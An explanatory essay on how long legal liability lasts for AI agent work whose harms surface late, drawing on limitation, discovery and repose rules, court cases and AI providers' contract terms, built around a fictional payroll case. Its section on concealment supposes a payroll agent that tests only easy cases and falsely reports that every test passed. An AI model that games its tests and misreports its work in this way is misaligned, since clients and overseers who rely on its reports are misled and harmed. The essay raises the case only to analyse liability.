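# How Long Accountability Should Last for AI Agent Work Whose Harms Appear Late

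## Background: late harms and the legal clocks that limit claims

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Firms sell the work of such agents, such as code, advice, filed forms and payments. Some of that work looks sound when the buyer receives it but causes a loss months or years later. Most legal systems limit how long the buyer has to bring a claim. These limits differ in length, in the event that starts them and in what can extend them, and the main ones were set decades before firms began selling agents' work.

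A fictional case shows how these legal clocks work. A firm with 800 hourly workers pays an agent provider $40,000 for a payroll integration, software that calculates wages from the hours recorded by the firm's time clocks. The provider's agent writes the code, and it passes the firm's acceptance tests, the checks a buyer runs before accepting the work. Fourteen months later, an accountant notices that the firm has been paying for more hours than its employees worked. The code rounds every shift up, so the average worker is paid for an extra 15 minutes each week. At $25 an hour, the overpayments total $300,000 over 60 weekly pay runs. The acceptance tests missed the error because every sample shift began and ended on the hour.

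The loss is seven and a half times the price of the work. The surfacing time, the time between delivery and someone noticing the fault, is 14 months. That figure is illustrative, and we would need data on real code to know whether it is typical.

### The parties and the outputs

The model developer trains the language model. The agent provider operates the agent and sells its work, and it may rent the model or be the developer. The client receives the work and relies on it. An injured third party is anyone outside the contract who suffers the loss. In the payroll case the client bore the loss, but if the code had rounded down, the workers would have lost the money, and they had no contract with the provider.

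Who lost the money affects how long a claim lasts, because claims for breach of contract and negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) often have different time limits. The client can sue the provider for breach of contract and perhaps also for negligence. A worker would normally have to sue the provider for negligence, or sue the employer and leave it to recover the money from the provider.

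The type of work the agent delivers also matters. The payroll integration is code that the client holds, runs and can change, and it has a clear delivery date. If the provider ran the same program on its own servers, the client would be using hosted software, which the provider can monitor and update every day, so the delivery date would be hard to fix. An agent might instead give advice, for example that a group of supervisors has no right to overtime pay. Nothing goes wrong until the client acts on the advice, and perhaps not until a regulator disagrees. Or the agent might complete transactions itself, by sending the wages and filing the tax returns. Each payment then has its own date, and the provider may be unable to reverse it.

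### Patent and latent defects

After accepting work, a client usually can't claim for faults it could have seen. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (2024), the rulebook for purchases by United States federal agencies, defines a latent defect as one that exists at acceptance and that a reasonable inspection cannot discover. Part 46 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (2026) classes every other defect present at acceptance as patent. A fault introduced after acceptance, for example when the client edits the code, is neither latent nor patent.

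Whether a defect counts as latent can decide a case. In a dispute over army trucks before the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, a federal clause made acceptance conclusive except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and any other exceptions in the contract. Even a latent defect does not let the government contest its acceptance indefinitely. Bradley's *Absent Timely Revocation, Government Acceptance Is Conclusive* (2020) describes a dispute over sights that the government had accepted and later called defective. The contract had no warranty, the government had not revoked its acceptance in time, and the contractor won.

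The provider has a decent argument that the payroll fault would not count as latent. The law firm Cohen Seglias cites a ruling that a defect was patent because the buyer could have found it "without undue effort", and one test shift ending at 5:07 would have exposed the rounding. The client would answer that a reasonable buyer checks a sample of ordinary payslips and does not look for edge cases in code it paid someone else to write. The client would lose that argument if it had known of the rounding when it accepted the code, because a known defect is patent. The rest of this section assumes that the fault is latent.

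### The devices that divide time

Two of the devices come from the contract. A warranty period is the time after acceptance when the client can demand that the provider correct defects, whatever the client signed at acceptance. Federal buyers set its length based on the item's useful life, its nature and trade custom, and they expect the contractor to charge for the added liability. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a warranty clause may not limit the government's rights over latent defects, so those rights can last longer than the warranty. A private client doesn't have this protection unless it negotiates for it, and its provider may well write into the contract that the warranty is the only remedy.

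A holdback, which builders call retainage, is a part of the price that the client keeps until the work has proved sound. Federal buyers use a narrower version when they accept work they know is incomplete or faulty. They should generally withhold at least the estimated cost of correcting it, plus the related profit. That cost can be estimated only when the fault is known, so for a latent defect the parties have to guess how much to withhold and for how long.

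The remaining devices come mostly from statutes and courts. A limitation period is the time a claimant has to sue, counted from accrual, when the claim comes into being. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gabelli v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2013), Chief Justice John Roberts restated the standard American rule that a claim accrues when the plaintiff has "a complete and present cause of ...". A contract claim normally accrues on the day of the breach. A negligence claim also requires damage, which in the payroll case occurs with the first wrong pay run, about a week after delivery. Both claims can accrue without the claimant knowing about the breach or the damage.

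Under American sales law, a buyer's time to sue can run out before the buyer discovers the breach. The New York State Senate's *Statute of Limitations in Contracts for Sale* (2014), New York's version of section 2-725 of the Uniform Commercial Code, gives the buyer four years. For a breach of warranty, the period ordinarily starts on delivery, even if the buyer is unaware of the breach. The parties may agree to shorten the period to as little as one year, but they may not lengthen it. If a warranty explicitly covers future performance and the buyer could find the breach only when that time came, the four years start when the buyer discovers or should have discovered the breach. The section governs sales of goods, so it may not cover custom code.

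The discovery rule starts the limitation period when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the harm and its cause. Courts developed it in eighteenth-century fraud cases, because a deceived person may have no reason to suspect anything. In *Gabelli*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend it to a government agency seeking penalties. The Securities and Exchange Commission had sued in April 2008 over trading that ended in August 2002, which was too late under a five-year limit. The Court reasoned that the agency exists to look for fraud and has the power to do so, while private victims "do not live in a state of constant investigation". A client that buys a payroll integration falls somewhere between the agency and a private victim, because it is not an investigator but does hold its own wage records.

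Courts do not always read the discovery rule into a statute that omits it. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reports that in *Rotkiske v. Klemm*, a debt-collection case, the Supreme Court counted a one-year limit from the violation because Congress had not written the rule into the law.

In England and Wales, the Latent Damage Act 1986 gives a claimant in negligence either six years from accrual or three years from the date of knowledge, whichever ends later. The claimant must know that the damage is serious enough to justify suing a defendant who could pay and did not dispute liability, that an act or omission of the alleged wrongdoer caused it at least in part, and who that wrongdoer is. The claimant does not need to know that the act was negligent in law. Facts that the claimant could reasonably have found out, if necessary with an expert's help, count as known. So a payroll manager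 who sees only that wages are up does not yet have that knowledge. But if an ordinary monthly reconciliation would have led back to the integration in month 3, the three years probably start then.

The provision does not apply to contract claims. These expire six years after the breach, according to the law firm Wright Hassall's *S.14A Limitation Act 1980*, so a client that discovers a fault in year seven has to sue in negligence.

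Tolling means pausing a time limit, for instance because the defendant hid the fault. English law reaches a similar result by delaying the start of the limit. Under the *Limitation Act 1980*, if the defendant deliberately conceals a relevant fact, the limit does not start to run until the claimant discovers the concealment or could have done so with reasonable diligence. Deliberately breaching a duty when the breach is unlikely to be discovered for some time also counts as concealment.

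A repose period, which British writers call a long-stop, is a fixed time limit that ends liability even if nobody could have known of the fault. It usually runs from the defendant's act or from delivery. The English limit for negligence is fifteen years from the last negligent act or omission, and it can extinguish a claim before the claim accrues. It does not apply if there was deliberate concealment, whereas American repose periods tend to be stricter. Justia's *California Public Employees’ Retirement System v. ANZ Securities, Inc* (2017) summarises a case in which a pension fund sued the underwriters of Lehman Brothers securities more than three years after the offerings. The fund argued in effect that other investors' pending class action had paused the deadline. The Supreme Court held that such a pause could not extend a three-year repose period. The law firm Paul Hastings, in *The US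 Supreme Court Decides American Pipe Tolling Does Not Apply*, quotes the Court's description of a statute of repose as "an absolute bar on a defendant's temporal liability".

### The clocks in the payroll case

Suppose the client held back 10% of the price, $4,000, for six months, and the contract included a twelve-month warranty. The liability tail, the whole period after delivery in which the client can still make the provider pay, then depends on the legal time limit that applies to the claim.

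| Months after delivery | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The client accepts the code. The warranty, the holdback, the American four-year limit, the English six-year limits and the English fifteen-year repose period all start, give or take a week or so. |
| 6 | The client pays over the $4,000 holdback. |
| 12 | The warranty ends. If the contract had cut the American limit to one year, that limit would end here too. |
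| 14 | The accountant finds the fault. A clock based on discovery starts. |
| 48 | The American four-year limit ends. |
| 50 | Three years from discovery end. This changes nothing in England, where the six years still have time to run. |
| 72 | The English six-year limits for contract and negligence end. |
| 86 | Six years from discovery end. An English client would have until now if the provider had hidden the fault. |
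| 180 | The English repose period ends any negligence claim that discovery had kept alive. |

The harm surfaces after 14 months, well within the statutory time limits. Only the time limits in the contract expired before anyone knew there was a problem. The contract's wording can therefore matter more than the statute. If the contract cuts the limit to one year, the client loses its American sales claim two months before the accountant notices anything. If the provider had instead expressly promised correct wages for the next 24 months, the future-performance exception might apply, and the four-year limit would run to month 62.

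The discovery rule matters when faults are found late. If the accountant had found the rounding after five years, the American limit would already have passed, but an English negligence claim would survive until month 96. If the accountant had found it after fourteen years, the English client would have only twelve months to sue before the repose period ended. After sixteen years, the claim would be barred.

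### Why the two sides want different clocks

A claimant needs time to notice the fault, trace it to its source and find out whom to sue, and can't start while the software appears to work. A defendant needs a date after which it can stop preparing for a claim. Until then, the provider has to keep the agent's logs, the client's instructions and the record of which model version did the work, and its insurer has to price a loss that may not appear for years. The provider also can't close its books on the job, because a $40,000 sale may still turn into a $300,000 debt. The U.S. Supreme Court made the general argument for an end date in *Gabelli*, quoting an older warning about claims revived after "evidence has been lost, memories have faded, and witnesses have disappeared".

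Courts weigh these interests inconsistently. Ochoa and Wistrich (2025) studied the purposes that judges give for time limits and found that rulings for plaintiffs tend to stress the claimant's diligence, while rulings for defendants tend to stress the value of repose. They think the choice depends partly on the result the court wants to reach. Legislatures sometimes write both interests into one rule. One American statute that the Court cited in *Gabelli* allows certain penalty actions for six years after the responsible official knew or should have known the facts, but no later than ten years after the act.

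There are four main positions on how long accountability for AI agents' work should last. Some people would end the provider's liability on a fixed date soon after delivery, much as most American states do for builders, though over longer periods. Others would count the client's time to claim only from the day it knew, or should have known, of the harm and its cause. A third group supports a holdback, which lets the client keep part of the price until the work has proved sound. A fourth would keep the provider liable for as long as it can still change, monitor or switch off what its agent delivered.

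## The case for an early, certain end to liability

Vendors that sell work made with AI tend to resist open-ended liability for it. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a September 2026 contract-drafting article from the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports their economic objection that the fee for a job can't easily support such liability, particularly when the damage appears well after delivery. In the payroll case, the provider earned $40,000 once, while the rounding error cost the client $5,000 a week. The loss equalled the fee after eight weeks and would have passed $1 million if nobody had noticed the error for four years.

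### What changes after delivery

A provider that faces a claim five years after the work has to prove what the client asked for, such as whether anyone told the agent to round shifts up. By then the instructions and the agent's logs may be gone. The client's records fade too, but the client decides when to sue and usually knows before the provider does which papers to keep. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, which contains the drafters' commentary on the American sales rule, calls the rule's four-year period the most appropriate to modern business practice, noting that businesses normally keep their records at least that long.

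Delivery also ends the provider's control over code that the client runs on its own machines. The provider can't inspect, patch or switch off the payroll integration, while the client's staff may change the overtime rule, replace the time clocks or connect a new accounting system. An overpayment in month 14 could then come from the provider's code, the client's changes or both, and each further year adds possible causes. This argument is much weaker for software that the provider hosts and updates itself.

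A deadline gives the client a reason to look for faults. The client sees its wage totals every week and can stop the loss at any time, whereas the provider sees nothing until someone complains. If the claim will lapse after a year, the client has good reason to reconcile hours against pay in month 3. But this works only for faults that a reasonable check would find. If the client has already made every sensible check, the deadline only decides who bears the loss.

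Long periods of liability are also hard for insurers. They can price a risk when their customers' losses happen at different times and for unrelated reasons. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) points out that software losses arrive together because a bug in one copy exists in every copy, which makes cyber-related injuries hard to insure. Agents may have the same problem, since one model can make the same mistake for many clients. Suppose the provider sells 200 payroll integrations a year with the same rounding error, and each client loses $300,000. One year's sales bring in $8 million and cause $60 million of losses. In the tenth year, an insurer would be covering 2,000 past jobs if liability never ended, but about 400 if it ended after two years. The shorter period would leave the losses just as correlated, but fewer years of work could lead to claims at once.

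### Repose periods for buildings

Builders had the same complaint decades earlier, and American legislatures responded with statutes. According to the National Academies' *Liability of Design-Builders for Design, Construction, and Acquisition Claims* (2015), an owner could discover a defect at any time, so a designer or contractor could in theory remain liable forever. The construction industry lobbied for an absolute end date. It worried most about personal injury suits by third parties, whose claims a builder can't limit by contract because it has no contract with them. Under the resulting statutes of repose, the period generally begins when the builder finishes its services or reaches substantial completion, the point at which the owner can put the building to use. Most states set the period at six to ten years.

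The Texas repose period is at the longer end. The law firm Porter Hedges gives it as generally ten years for private projects and eight for most public ones, with one or two more years if the owner presents a written claim near the end. Within that period, contract claims have an ordinary four-year limitation period. Courts sometimes delay the start of the four years until discovery, if the injury was inherently undiscoverable and the evidence of it is objectively verifiable. An owner who finds a hidden defect in a private building in year seven may therefore still have a claim, but one who finds it in year thirteen does not, because the discovery rule doesn't extend the repose period.

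Virginia's period is five years, and a stadium case there shows how severe it can be. The design called for 32 concrete frames to support the roof and upper seating. Each frame had hollow conduits containing steel tendons or bars, which the builder was supposed to fill with grout to strengthen the frames and keep the steel from corroding. About ten years after completion, the owner realised that many conduits held too little grout or none, that the steel in them had corroded, and that three conduits contained no steel. It alleged that the builder had physically concealed the faults. The trial court held that two five-year limits, one for contract claims and one for construction projects, barred the entire suit. The Supreme Court of Virginia affirmed and also refused to let the owner sue for fraud, which neither limit would have barred.

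A provider that wants its liability to end after twelve months can cite these building statutes as precedent for a fixed end, but not for one that early. Even under Virginia's five-year limit, the payroll client that found its fault in month 14 would have almost four years left to sue. The provider could argue that the period should match the product's useful life, as Congress perhaps had in mind when it chose eighteen years for small aircraft, and that firms replace software sooner than buildings. That would justify a shorter period for code, though probably not one as short as a year for a payroll system that a firm expects to run for five years or more.

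### A claim that expires before anyone knows of it

The 2014 U.S. Supreme Court case *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* is the standard example of how a repose period can bar a suit by someone who had no way to sue in time. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2014), CTS Corporation ran an electronics plant in Asheville, North Carolina, from 1959 to 1985 and stored chemicals there. It sold the property in 1987. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Decides CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* reports that owners of that land and adjacent land sued in 2011, alleging that they had learned only in 2009, from the Environmental Protection Agency, that their groundwater was contaminated.

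North Carolina cut off such claims ten years after the defendant's last culpable act. If that act was the 1987 sale, the claims expired in 1997, twelve years before the owners learned of them.

The owners relied on CERCLA, the federal law on cleaning up hazardous waste, which overrides state limitation periods in some contamination cases so that they start on discovery. They argued that it also overrode the repose period. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for a 7–2 majority that Congress had displaced only statutes of limitations (Barclay, 2015). According to Arnold & Porter, the Court distinguished the two by explaining that a legislature setting a repose period decides that the defendant's exposure should end on a fixed date.

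The Court decided only which law applied, not whether ten years was fair to people drinking from the wells. North Carolina's legislature has since exempted groundwater contamination from the repose period, according to Barclay. Supporters of finality have to accept outcomes like the one in this case for at least some clients. They can argue that any end date will bar claims from a few people who could not have acted sooner, but that without one, the seller of every old plant or program must keep preparing for a suit that will probably never come.

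### The American sales rule

Section 2-725 of the Uniform Commercial Code also ends liability early, though it is an ordinary limitation period. Its four years usually run from delivery, whether or not the buyer knows of the breach.

The rule can be as harsh as a repose period when harm appears slowly. The Hawaii State Legislature's case notes include an asbestos suit in which a court held that the warranty claims had expired no later than four years after the last alleged exposure, though asbestos diseases often take decades to appear. Unlike a strict repose period, the rule leaves room for tolling. The New York State Senate's text of section 2-725 leaves the state's tolling law unchanged, so the clock may stop if the seller hid the fault.

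The exception for warranties of future performance depends on wording. If the payroll provider promises that its code "calculates wages correctly", a court will probably read the promise as a description of the code on the day of delivery, and the four years start then. If it promises correct wages until a named date, the promise explicitly covers the future, and the four years may instead start when the breach is discovered. Courts don't always require a date. Hawaii's notes record a ruling that an art dealer's warranty of authenticity counted as a warranty of future performance. A provider that wants a certain end to its liability therefore has to be careful with both its sales language and its contract.

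The contract can also shorten the time to sue to as little as one year under section 2-725. Builders get a similar result by fixing the date when claims accrue, which starts the limitation period. Porter Hedges describes a 2023 case in which a standard form contract treated every claim over work done before substantial completion as accruing no later than that date. A Texas appeals court held that this wording excluded the discovery rule, and the owner's claims failed. An agent provider could use almost the same clause, with acceptance in place of substantial completion.

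It is uncertain whether section 2-725 applies to an agent's work, because it governs sales of goods. Musser cites a collection of cases in which courts treated software as covered by the Uniform Commercial Code, and an academic comparison of rulings that disagree on whether software is a "product", the parallel question in tort law. A packaged program that many customers buy looks most like goods. The payroll integration is harder to classify, because the client is paying mainly for someone to write code to its specification, and when a contract mixes goods and services, American courts often ask which predominates. Advice about overtime pay is almost certainly a service, and providing access to hosted software doesn't involve delivering a thing.

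If the work is a service, the state's general limit for contracts applies instead. The National Academies put that limit at three to six years in most states for written contracts, and at six in New York. A New York client could therefore have four years or six to sue over the same rounding error, depending on how a court classified the code. Either limit would allow a claim over a fault found in month 14, but only the six-year limit would allow one over a fault found in year five.

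### What AI providers' contracts do now

AI companies mostly limit the amount they might have to pay and leave the time limits to the law. In its *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026), which cover the software-writing agent Devin, Cognition warrants only its legal existence and its authority to sign. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as posted in November 2026, and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement follow a similar pattern.

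| Company | Promise about the work | Most it will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | None. The client takes the service "as is" and must check factual statements in the output before relying on them. | What the client paid in the twelve months before the event giving rise to the claim |
| Anthropic | None. The client takes the outputs "as is" and must decide whether they suit its use. | The fees the client paid in the previous twelve months |
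| OpenAI | The service will match its documentation during the contract term. OpenAI does not promise accurate content. | What the client paid in the twelve months before the event, with no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

If the payroll contract used Cognition's wording, the cap would depend on what counts as the "event giving rise to the claim." The client paid $36,000 on acceptance and released the $4,000 holdback in month 6. If the event is the first wrong pay run, a week after delivery, the cap is $36,000. If it is the client's discovery of the fault in month 14, the cap is $4,000, because the client paid only the holdback in the preceding twelve months. On that second reading, the cap for a fault found in month 20 would be zero. A cap on money can therefore also work as a time limit for a one-off job. This doesn't happen to a subscriber that keeps paying every month,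 because each twelve-month period includes new payments.

The client might recover less than the cap. Cognition's terms exclude consequential losses and "increased costs", and its lawyers could argue that overpaid wages are either. New York law governs the terms, which do not shorten the time to sue, so the client could have four or six years to bring a claim worth at most 12% of its $300,000 loss.

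Morgan Lewis's lawyers think a blanket disclaimer goes too far because it can leave the client with risks from a production method it never controlled. They propose dividing responsibility by who controlled the cause. The vendor would answer for producing work that meets the specification, including proper testing and the use of approved models. The client would answer for the data and instructions it supplied, for changes after delivery, for use outside the agreed purpose, and for acting without a review it had agreed to carry out. Ordinary defects would stay under the contract's general cap, and the vendor would first get the chance to correct the work. In their example, a vendor pays for a security vulnerability in the code it delivered, but the client bears the risk if it modifies the code without retesting it.

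Under this split, the payroll provider is responsible because the rounding was in the code on the first day. If the rounding had done no harm until the client installed new time clocks in month 9 without retesting, the client would bear much or all of the loss. The split deals with the complaint about later changes without setting an end date. But it requires evidence of what the code looked like at delivery, which gets harder to produce every year, so a provider could accept the split and still ask for a fixed end date.

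### The objection that careless work goes unpunished

A low cap and a short liability period can make carelessness profitable. Suppose one more round of testing would have caught the rounding error at a cost to the provider of $2,000, and one job in twenty contains a fault like this. The client's expected loss is 5% of $300,000, or $15,000, so the testing is well worth its cost. But with liability capped at $36,000, the provider's expected payout is only $1,800, so it saves money by skipping the test. If the contract also ends all claims after twelve months, a fault that surfaces in month 14 costs the provider nothing.

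Under the economic loss rule in American law, a person generally can't sue in negligence for a purely financial loss, with no injury or property damage. Musser calls the rule the main reason software developers face almost no tort liability for such losses, although it varies by state. Courts also routinely enforce the disclaimers in software contracts, even when the client had no chance to negotiate them.

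Defenders of short liability reply that the market punishes careless providers. Clients will pay less for work that nobody stands behind, a client that wants longer protection can buy it, and a provider whose code keeps failing will lose customers. There is some evidence for this in *AI should earn its keep* (Wu, 2026), which announced that Cognition would guarantee the productivity of Devin, though no law required it to. Software estimates how many hours a human engineer would have needed for each piece of useful work. Near the end of the annual contract, Cognition converts the hours to dollars. If the total is less than the value of the client's usage, Cognition makes up the difference in usage credits, up to $10 million.

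The guarantee would not have helped the payroll client. The integration passed its tests and went into use, so the estimator would probably have counted it as useful output. The annual comparison would also have come two months before anyone found the error. Cognition's *The AI Productivity Guarantee* limits the offer to enterprise customers that use the agent at meaningful scale. Large buyers can bargain for more anyway, unlike firms that click through standard terms. Morgan Lewis reports that sophisticated customers increasingly ask for accuracy standards and real remedies.

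Reputation depends on news spreading, and contracts can slow that spread. Cognition's terms forbid clients to publish benchmarks or performance information about the service, and require disputes to go to arbitration, which is usually private. The price argument has a similar weakness with latent defects, because a buyer that can't tell tested code from untested code at delivery has no reason to pay more for tested code.

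Musser's own proposal starts from that gap in knowledge. Clients of lawyers and other professionals can't judge the work either, so courts let them sue for malpractice over financial losses and tend to distrust contract terms that disclaim that liability. Musser would treat software development the same way, but would allow claims only by people in "near-privity", those with a contractual or nearly contractual relationship with the developer. The payroll client could then sue for careless work despite the economic loss rule. The workers probably could not have sued if the code had underpaid them.

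Limiting who can claim, instead of when, also keeps a provider's exposure finite, so it is an alternative to an early end date. It would help a provider with one client per job more than a vendor with millions of customers for the same program. Musser concedes that one bad update could still ruin such a vendor, and leaves room for legislatures to try capping damages as well.

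## The case for starting the clock when the harm can be known

In 1969 a manufacturer hired consulting engineers to design an extension to its factory, and the engineers chose the wrong materials for a chimney. The chimney had cracked by April 1970, but nobody could have found the defect before 1972. In *Pirelli General Cable Works v Oscar Faber and Partners* (1983), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the claim arose when the chimney cracked, whether or not anyone could have discovered the damage. The six-year limit had therefore ended by April 1976, before the manufacturer learned the cause in 1977.

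The owner had about four years in which a careful inspection would have saved its claim. But under the court's rule, the claim would have expired on the same day even if the cracks had stayed undetectable until 1977. Supporters of a discovery rule object to that result because a deadline can make people sue promptly only once they have some reason to think they have a claim, and a right that expires before that point doesn't protect them.

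Supporters also argue that a clock running from delivery gives providers less financial reason to find hidden faults. Suppose there are two possible faults with the figures used earlier, so that each causes $300,000 in harm, is present in one job in twenty, and would be caught by a $2,000 test. One shows up within two months and the other after five years. With a four-year limit from delivery and no cap on damages, testing for the early fault saves the provider $15,000 in expected liability, while testing for the late one saves nothing. A provider that looks only at its own costs will therefore test only for the early fault.

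### Three years from knowledge, fifteen at most

Parliament responded to the problem with the Latent Damage Act 1986. The law firm CMS, in *Latent Damage Act*, explains that the Act was mainly meant to help buyers of property who found hidden defects after their contractual time limits had expired. The Act kept the six-year period from accrual, added an alternative period of three years from knowledge, and capped both with a fifteen-year repose period. The EU also combines a period based on knowledge with an outer limit for defective products.

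The Act's list of what a claimant must know suits the payroll case fairly well. A loss of $5,000 a week is serious enough to sue over, and a higher wage bill alone doesn't show that the provider is at fault, because the client may have hired people or approved more overtime. The client knows the provider's name from the contract but may not know which company trained the underlying model, so the three years could start later for a claim against the model developer than for one against the provider. If the code had underpaid the workers, they might not have known that an outside firm wrote it.

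Under the *Limitation Act 1980*, which contains these rules, the knowledge of anyone who previously held the claim also counts. A company that buys the payroll firm's business and its legal claims can't restart the clock by saying it has only just learned of the fault.

These rules cover only negligence, so an English court would first have to accept that the provider owed the client a duty to protect it from purely financial loss. Professional advisers often owe this duty, but software suppliers may not. A client can get more time under the contract more simply if the parties sign it as a deed, which CMS notes extends the limit from six years after breach to twelve.

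### What the claimant should have known

Few claimants admit to having known about a fault for years, so most disputes concern what they should have known. *Invercargill City Council v Hamlin* (1996) is a leading case on hidden defects in houses. According to vLex's *Hamlin v. Invercargill (City)* (1996), a New Zealand council's inspector approved a house's foundations in 1972. Cracks appeared in the brickwork and a kitchen wall in 1974, and in the foundation wall in the early 1980s. A builder told the owner in 1989 that the foundations were defective, and the owner sued the council in 1990.

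If the six-year limit had run from the first cracks, it would have ended around 1980. The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from New Zealand, ruled for the owner, holding that the limit began to run only once the damage was serious or plain enough that a sensible person would have called in an expert. Small cracks in a new house have many innocent causes, and the owner had not connected his with the foundations.

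The Privy Council reasoned that the owner of a house with a hidden defect has lost nothing as long as the defect does not affect the market value, and that without a loss there is no claim in negligence. This reasoning would not help the payroll client, which began losing money with the first wrong pay run. It fits a security hole in delivered code much better, because the hole costs the client nothing until someone exploits it or a buyer of the business finds it. A court that followed *Hamlin* might therefore start the clock years after delivery. New Zealand's courts have kept to the *Hamlin* line on councils' liability, as the Supreme Court recorded in *Body Corp No 207624 v North Shore City Council*.

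The result can depend on who has to prove when the harm could have been known. In a New Zealand dispute over a leaky house, a judgment published by the Ministry of Justice required the council to prove that the claim was too late by showing that the owner knew of the defects before a certain day, or could have discovered them with reasonable diligence. English law generally puts the burden on a claimant who relies on the later, knowledge-based period. The difference matters for the payroll client because the best evidence of what it should have noticed is in its own accounts, which the provider can see only after a suit begins.

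### American courts on both sides

The U.S. Supreme Court has applied the discovery rule in some cases and refused it in others. In *Urie v. Thompson* (1949), a railwayman became too ill to work after breathing in silica dust on steam locomotives for about thirty years. Federal law gave him three years to sue from the day his claim "accrued". Under the railway's argument, his claim would have expired while the disease was still developing unnoticed. The Court held that the claim accrued only when the disease showed itself.

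In *Rotkiske v. Klemm* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court instead started the clock when the violation occurred. A debt collector had sued a man in 2009 and delivered the court papers to an address where he no longer lived. He learned of the judgment against him in 2014, when a lender turned down his mortgage application. By then the one-year limit for suing the collector had long passed.

The two rulings can be reconciled because the statutes differ. The railway statute left the word "accrued" undefined, so the Court could decide what it meant, whereas the debt-collection statute specified the event that starts the clock. Section 2-725 of the Uniform Commercial Code also specifies the event, so an American client that bought code as goods is unlikely to persuade a judge to add a discovery rule. To get more time, it needs a warranty of future performance, proof that the provider hid the fault,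 or a new statute.

### When an AI audit is cheap

To find the defect, the homeowner in *Hamlin* would have had to pay a builder to dig around his foundations, whereas the payroll client could paste the integration's code into an AI model and ask whether it pays people correctly, perhaps for a few dollars. English law treats a client as knowing what reasonable expert advice would have revealed, and the less that advice costs, the harder it is to argue that seeking it would have been unreasonable.

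A provider could make a strong argument that, if the audit is good enough to find the rounding, the client should have known of it on the day of delivery, so the three years started then. If courts accepted that argument for every fault an audit can detect, the discovery clock would start at delivery for most code, as it did under the rule that the discovery rule was meant to replace.

One good reply is that the client should have to audit the code only once something looks wrong, such as a wage bill that no longer matches the hours. Likewise, the owner in *Hamlin* had to call an expert only once the cracks were bad enough, and nobody expects the owner of a sound-looking house to commission surveys. Another is that the provider can run the same audit before delivery. One check by the provider could protect 200 clients, whereas each client would have to check its own copy. It would therefore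 be odd for the low price of an audit to excuse the provider and count against the client.

A judge might think it better to start the clock when the harm could reasonably be known, but what counts as reasonable will probably change with ordinary practice. If most firms come to audit the code they buy, a court will expect it of the rest. The starting date could also move as audit tools improve. A fault that no audit could find in 2026 might be easy to find in 2028, and a court would then have to decide when a reasonable client would have checked its old code again.

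If only an expert could have found the fault, the Act does not treat the client as knowing of it, as long as the client took all reasonable steps to get expert advice and act on it. A client whose audit missed the rounding would therefore have a good case, but a client whose audit listed it at number 41 of sixty possible problems would have a poor one if nobody had read past the first page. Clients and providers could avoid much of this argument by agreeing in the contract on a date for one audit, who pays for it, and what it should cover.

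### When the agent hides its own fault

In *Canada Square v Potter* (2023), a claim to recover money paid for payment protection insurance, the UK Supreme Court settled what counts as deliberate concealment, which delays the start of an English time limit. HSF Kramer's *Supreme Court clarifies deliberate concealment gateway for postponing limitation* (2023) reports that the court unanimously let the claimant rely on the concealment. According to Mishcon de Reya's *"Deliberate concealment" unveiled* (2023), a defendant conceals a fact by hiding it or by failing to disclose it, even without a duty to disclose. But the concealment has to be intentional, not merely reckless.

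Suppose the payroll agent's log shows that it could not calculate pay for part-hours correctly, chose to test only shifts that began and ended on the hour, and reported that every test had passed. Nobody at the provider read the log. If the agent is only a tool, no person intended to hide anything, so the clock keeps running. The clock could keep running even if the provider knew that its agents sometimes cover up failures and sold their work anyway, because a court might well call that reckless rather than intentional.

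The client could argue that the agent's conduct counts as the provider's. Stephenson Harwood's *Skeletons in the closet* describes the test as covering concealment by a defendant "or their agent". In law, however, an agent is a person or firm authorized to act for someone else, and a program is neither. A court would have to extend the word to software, then decide whether a program can intend to conceal something. The argument for extending it is that a provider would probably have to answer for a human contractor who rigged the tests, and should not be better off for using software instead.

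The client's case is much easier if someone at the provider later reads the log and stays silent, because knowingly staying silent can be concealment. This gives the provider a reason not to read its logs. A contract can remove that reason by treating the provider as knowing whatever the agent recorded.

### Reopening claims that had expired

A legislature can also extend a time limit after it has expired. In 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, exposed dangerous building work of a kind that was often far too old to sue over. Under the Defective Premises Act 1972, owners had six years to claim for homes that were unfit to live in. The Building Safety Act 2022 gave them fifteen years for future claims. Part 5 of the Act, *Other provision about safety, standards etc*, gave them thirty years for claims that had arisen before the change took effect on 28 June 2022 (Royal Institute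 of British Architects, *New liability period for buildings comes into force on 28 June*, 2022).

For example, a claim over a flat finished in July 1995 expired in July 2001, but the Act revived it almost 21 years later, and it finally lapsed in July 2025. By the time the claim was revived, the builder may have destroyed its drawings and let its insurance end. Butler's *The Limitation Game* considers whether defendants could resist revived claims because they can no longer have a fair trial, and the law firm Collyer Bristow thinks the thirty-year period raises fundamental issues about the balance between claimants and defendants. The Act does let a court dismiss a revived claim if hearing it would breach the defendant's human rights.

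Parliament chose a long fixed limit here instead of a discovery rule. A fixed limit avoids arguments about who knew what. The thirty years run from the date the claim arose, which for a new home is normally its completion, so an owner who learns of the defect in year 31 has no claim. Oxford Law Blogs links the new fifteen-year period to the repose period in the 1986 Act.

The episode weakens the case for ending liability early, which depends on providers knowing that old work can no longer lead to claims. Builders had a fixed end date but lost it after a disaster made it look indefensible. An agent provider with a twelve-month limit and thousands of clients affected by the same hidden fault might face a similar change in the law. A longer period that lets most injured clients sue may be more likely to last.

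### The AI LEAD Act

US Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a Senate bill, would give people harmed by AI a discovery rule with no outer limit. A claimant could sue within four years of the date when they discovered both the harm and its cause, or should have discovered both with reasonable care. The clock would stop for children and for people who lack the mental capacity to make legal decisions, and while a suit against a developer or deployer is in progress.

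The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights under it or unreasonably limit liability. A clause that cut the four years to one would probably fail that test. The bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm. The National Law Review says this raises fairness and due process concerns.

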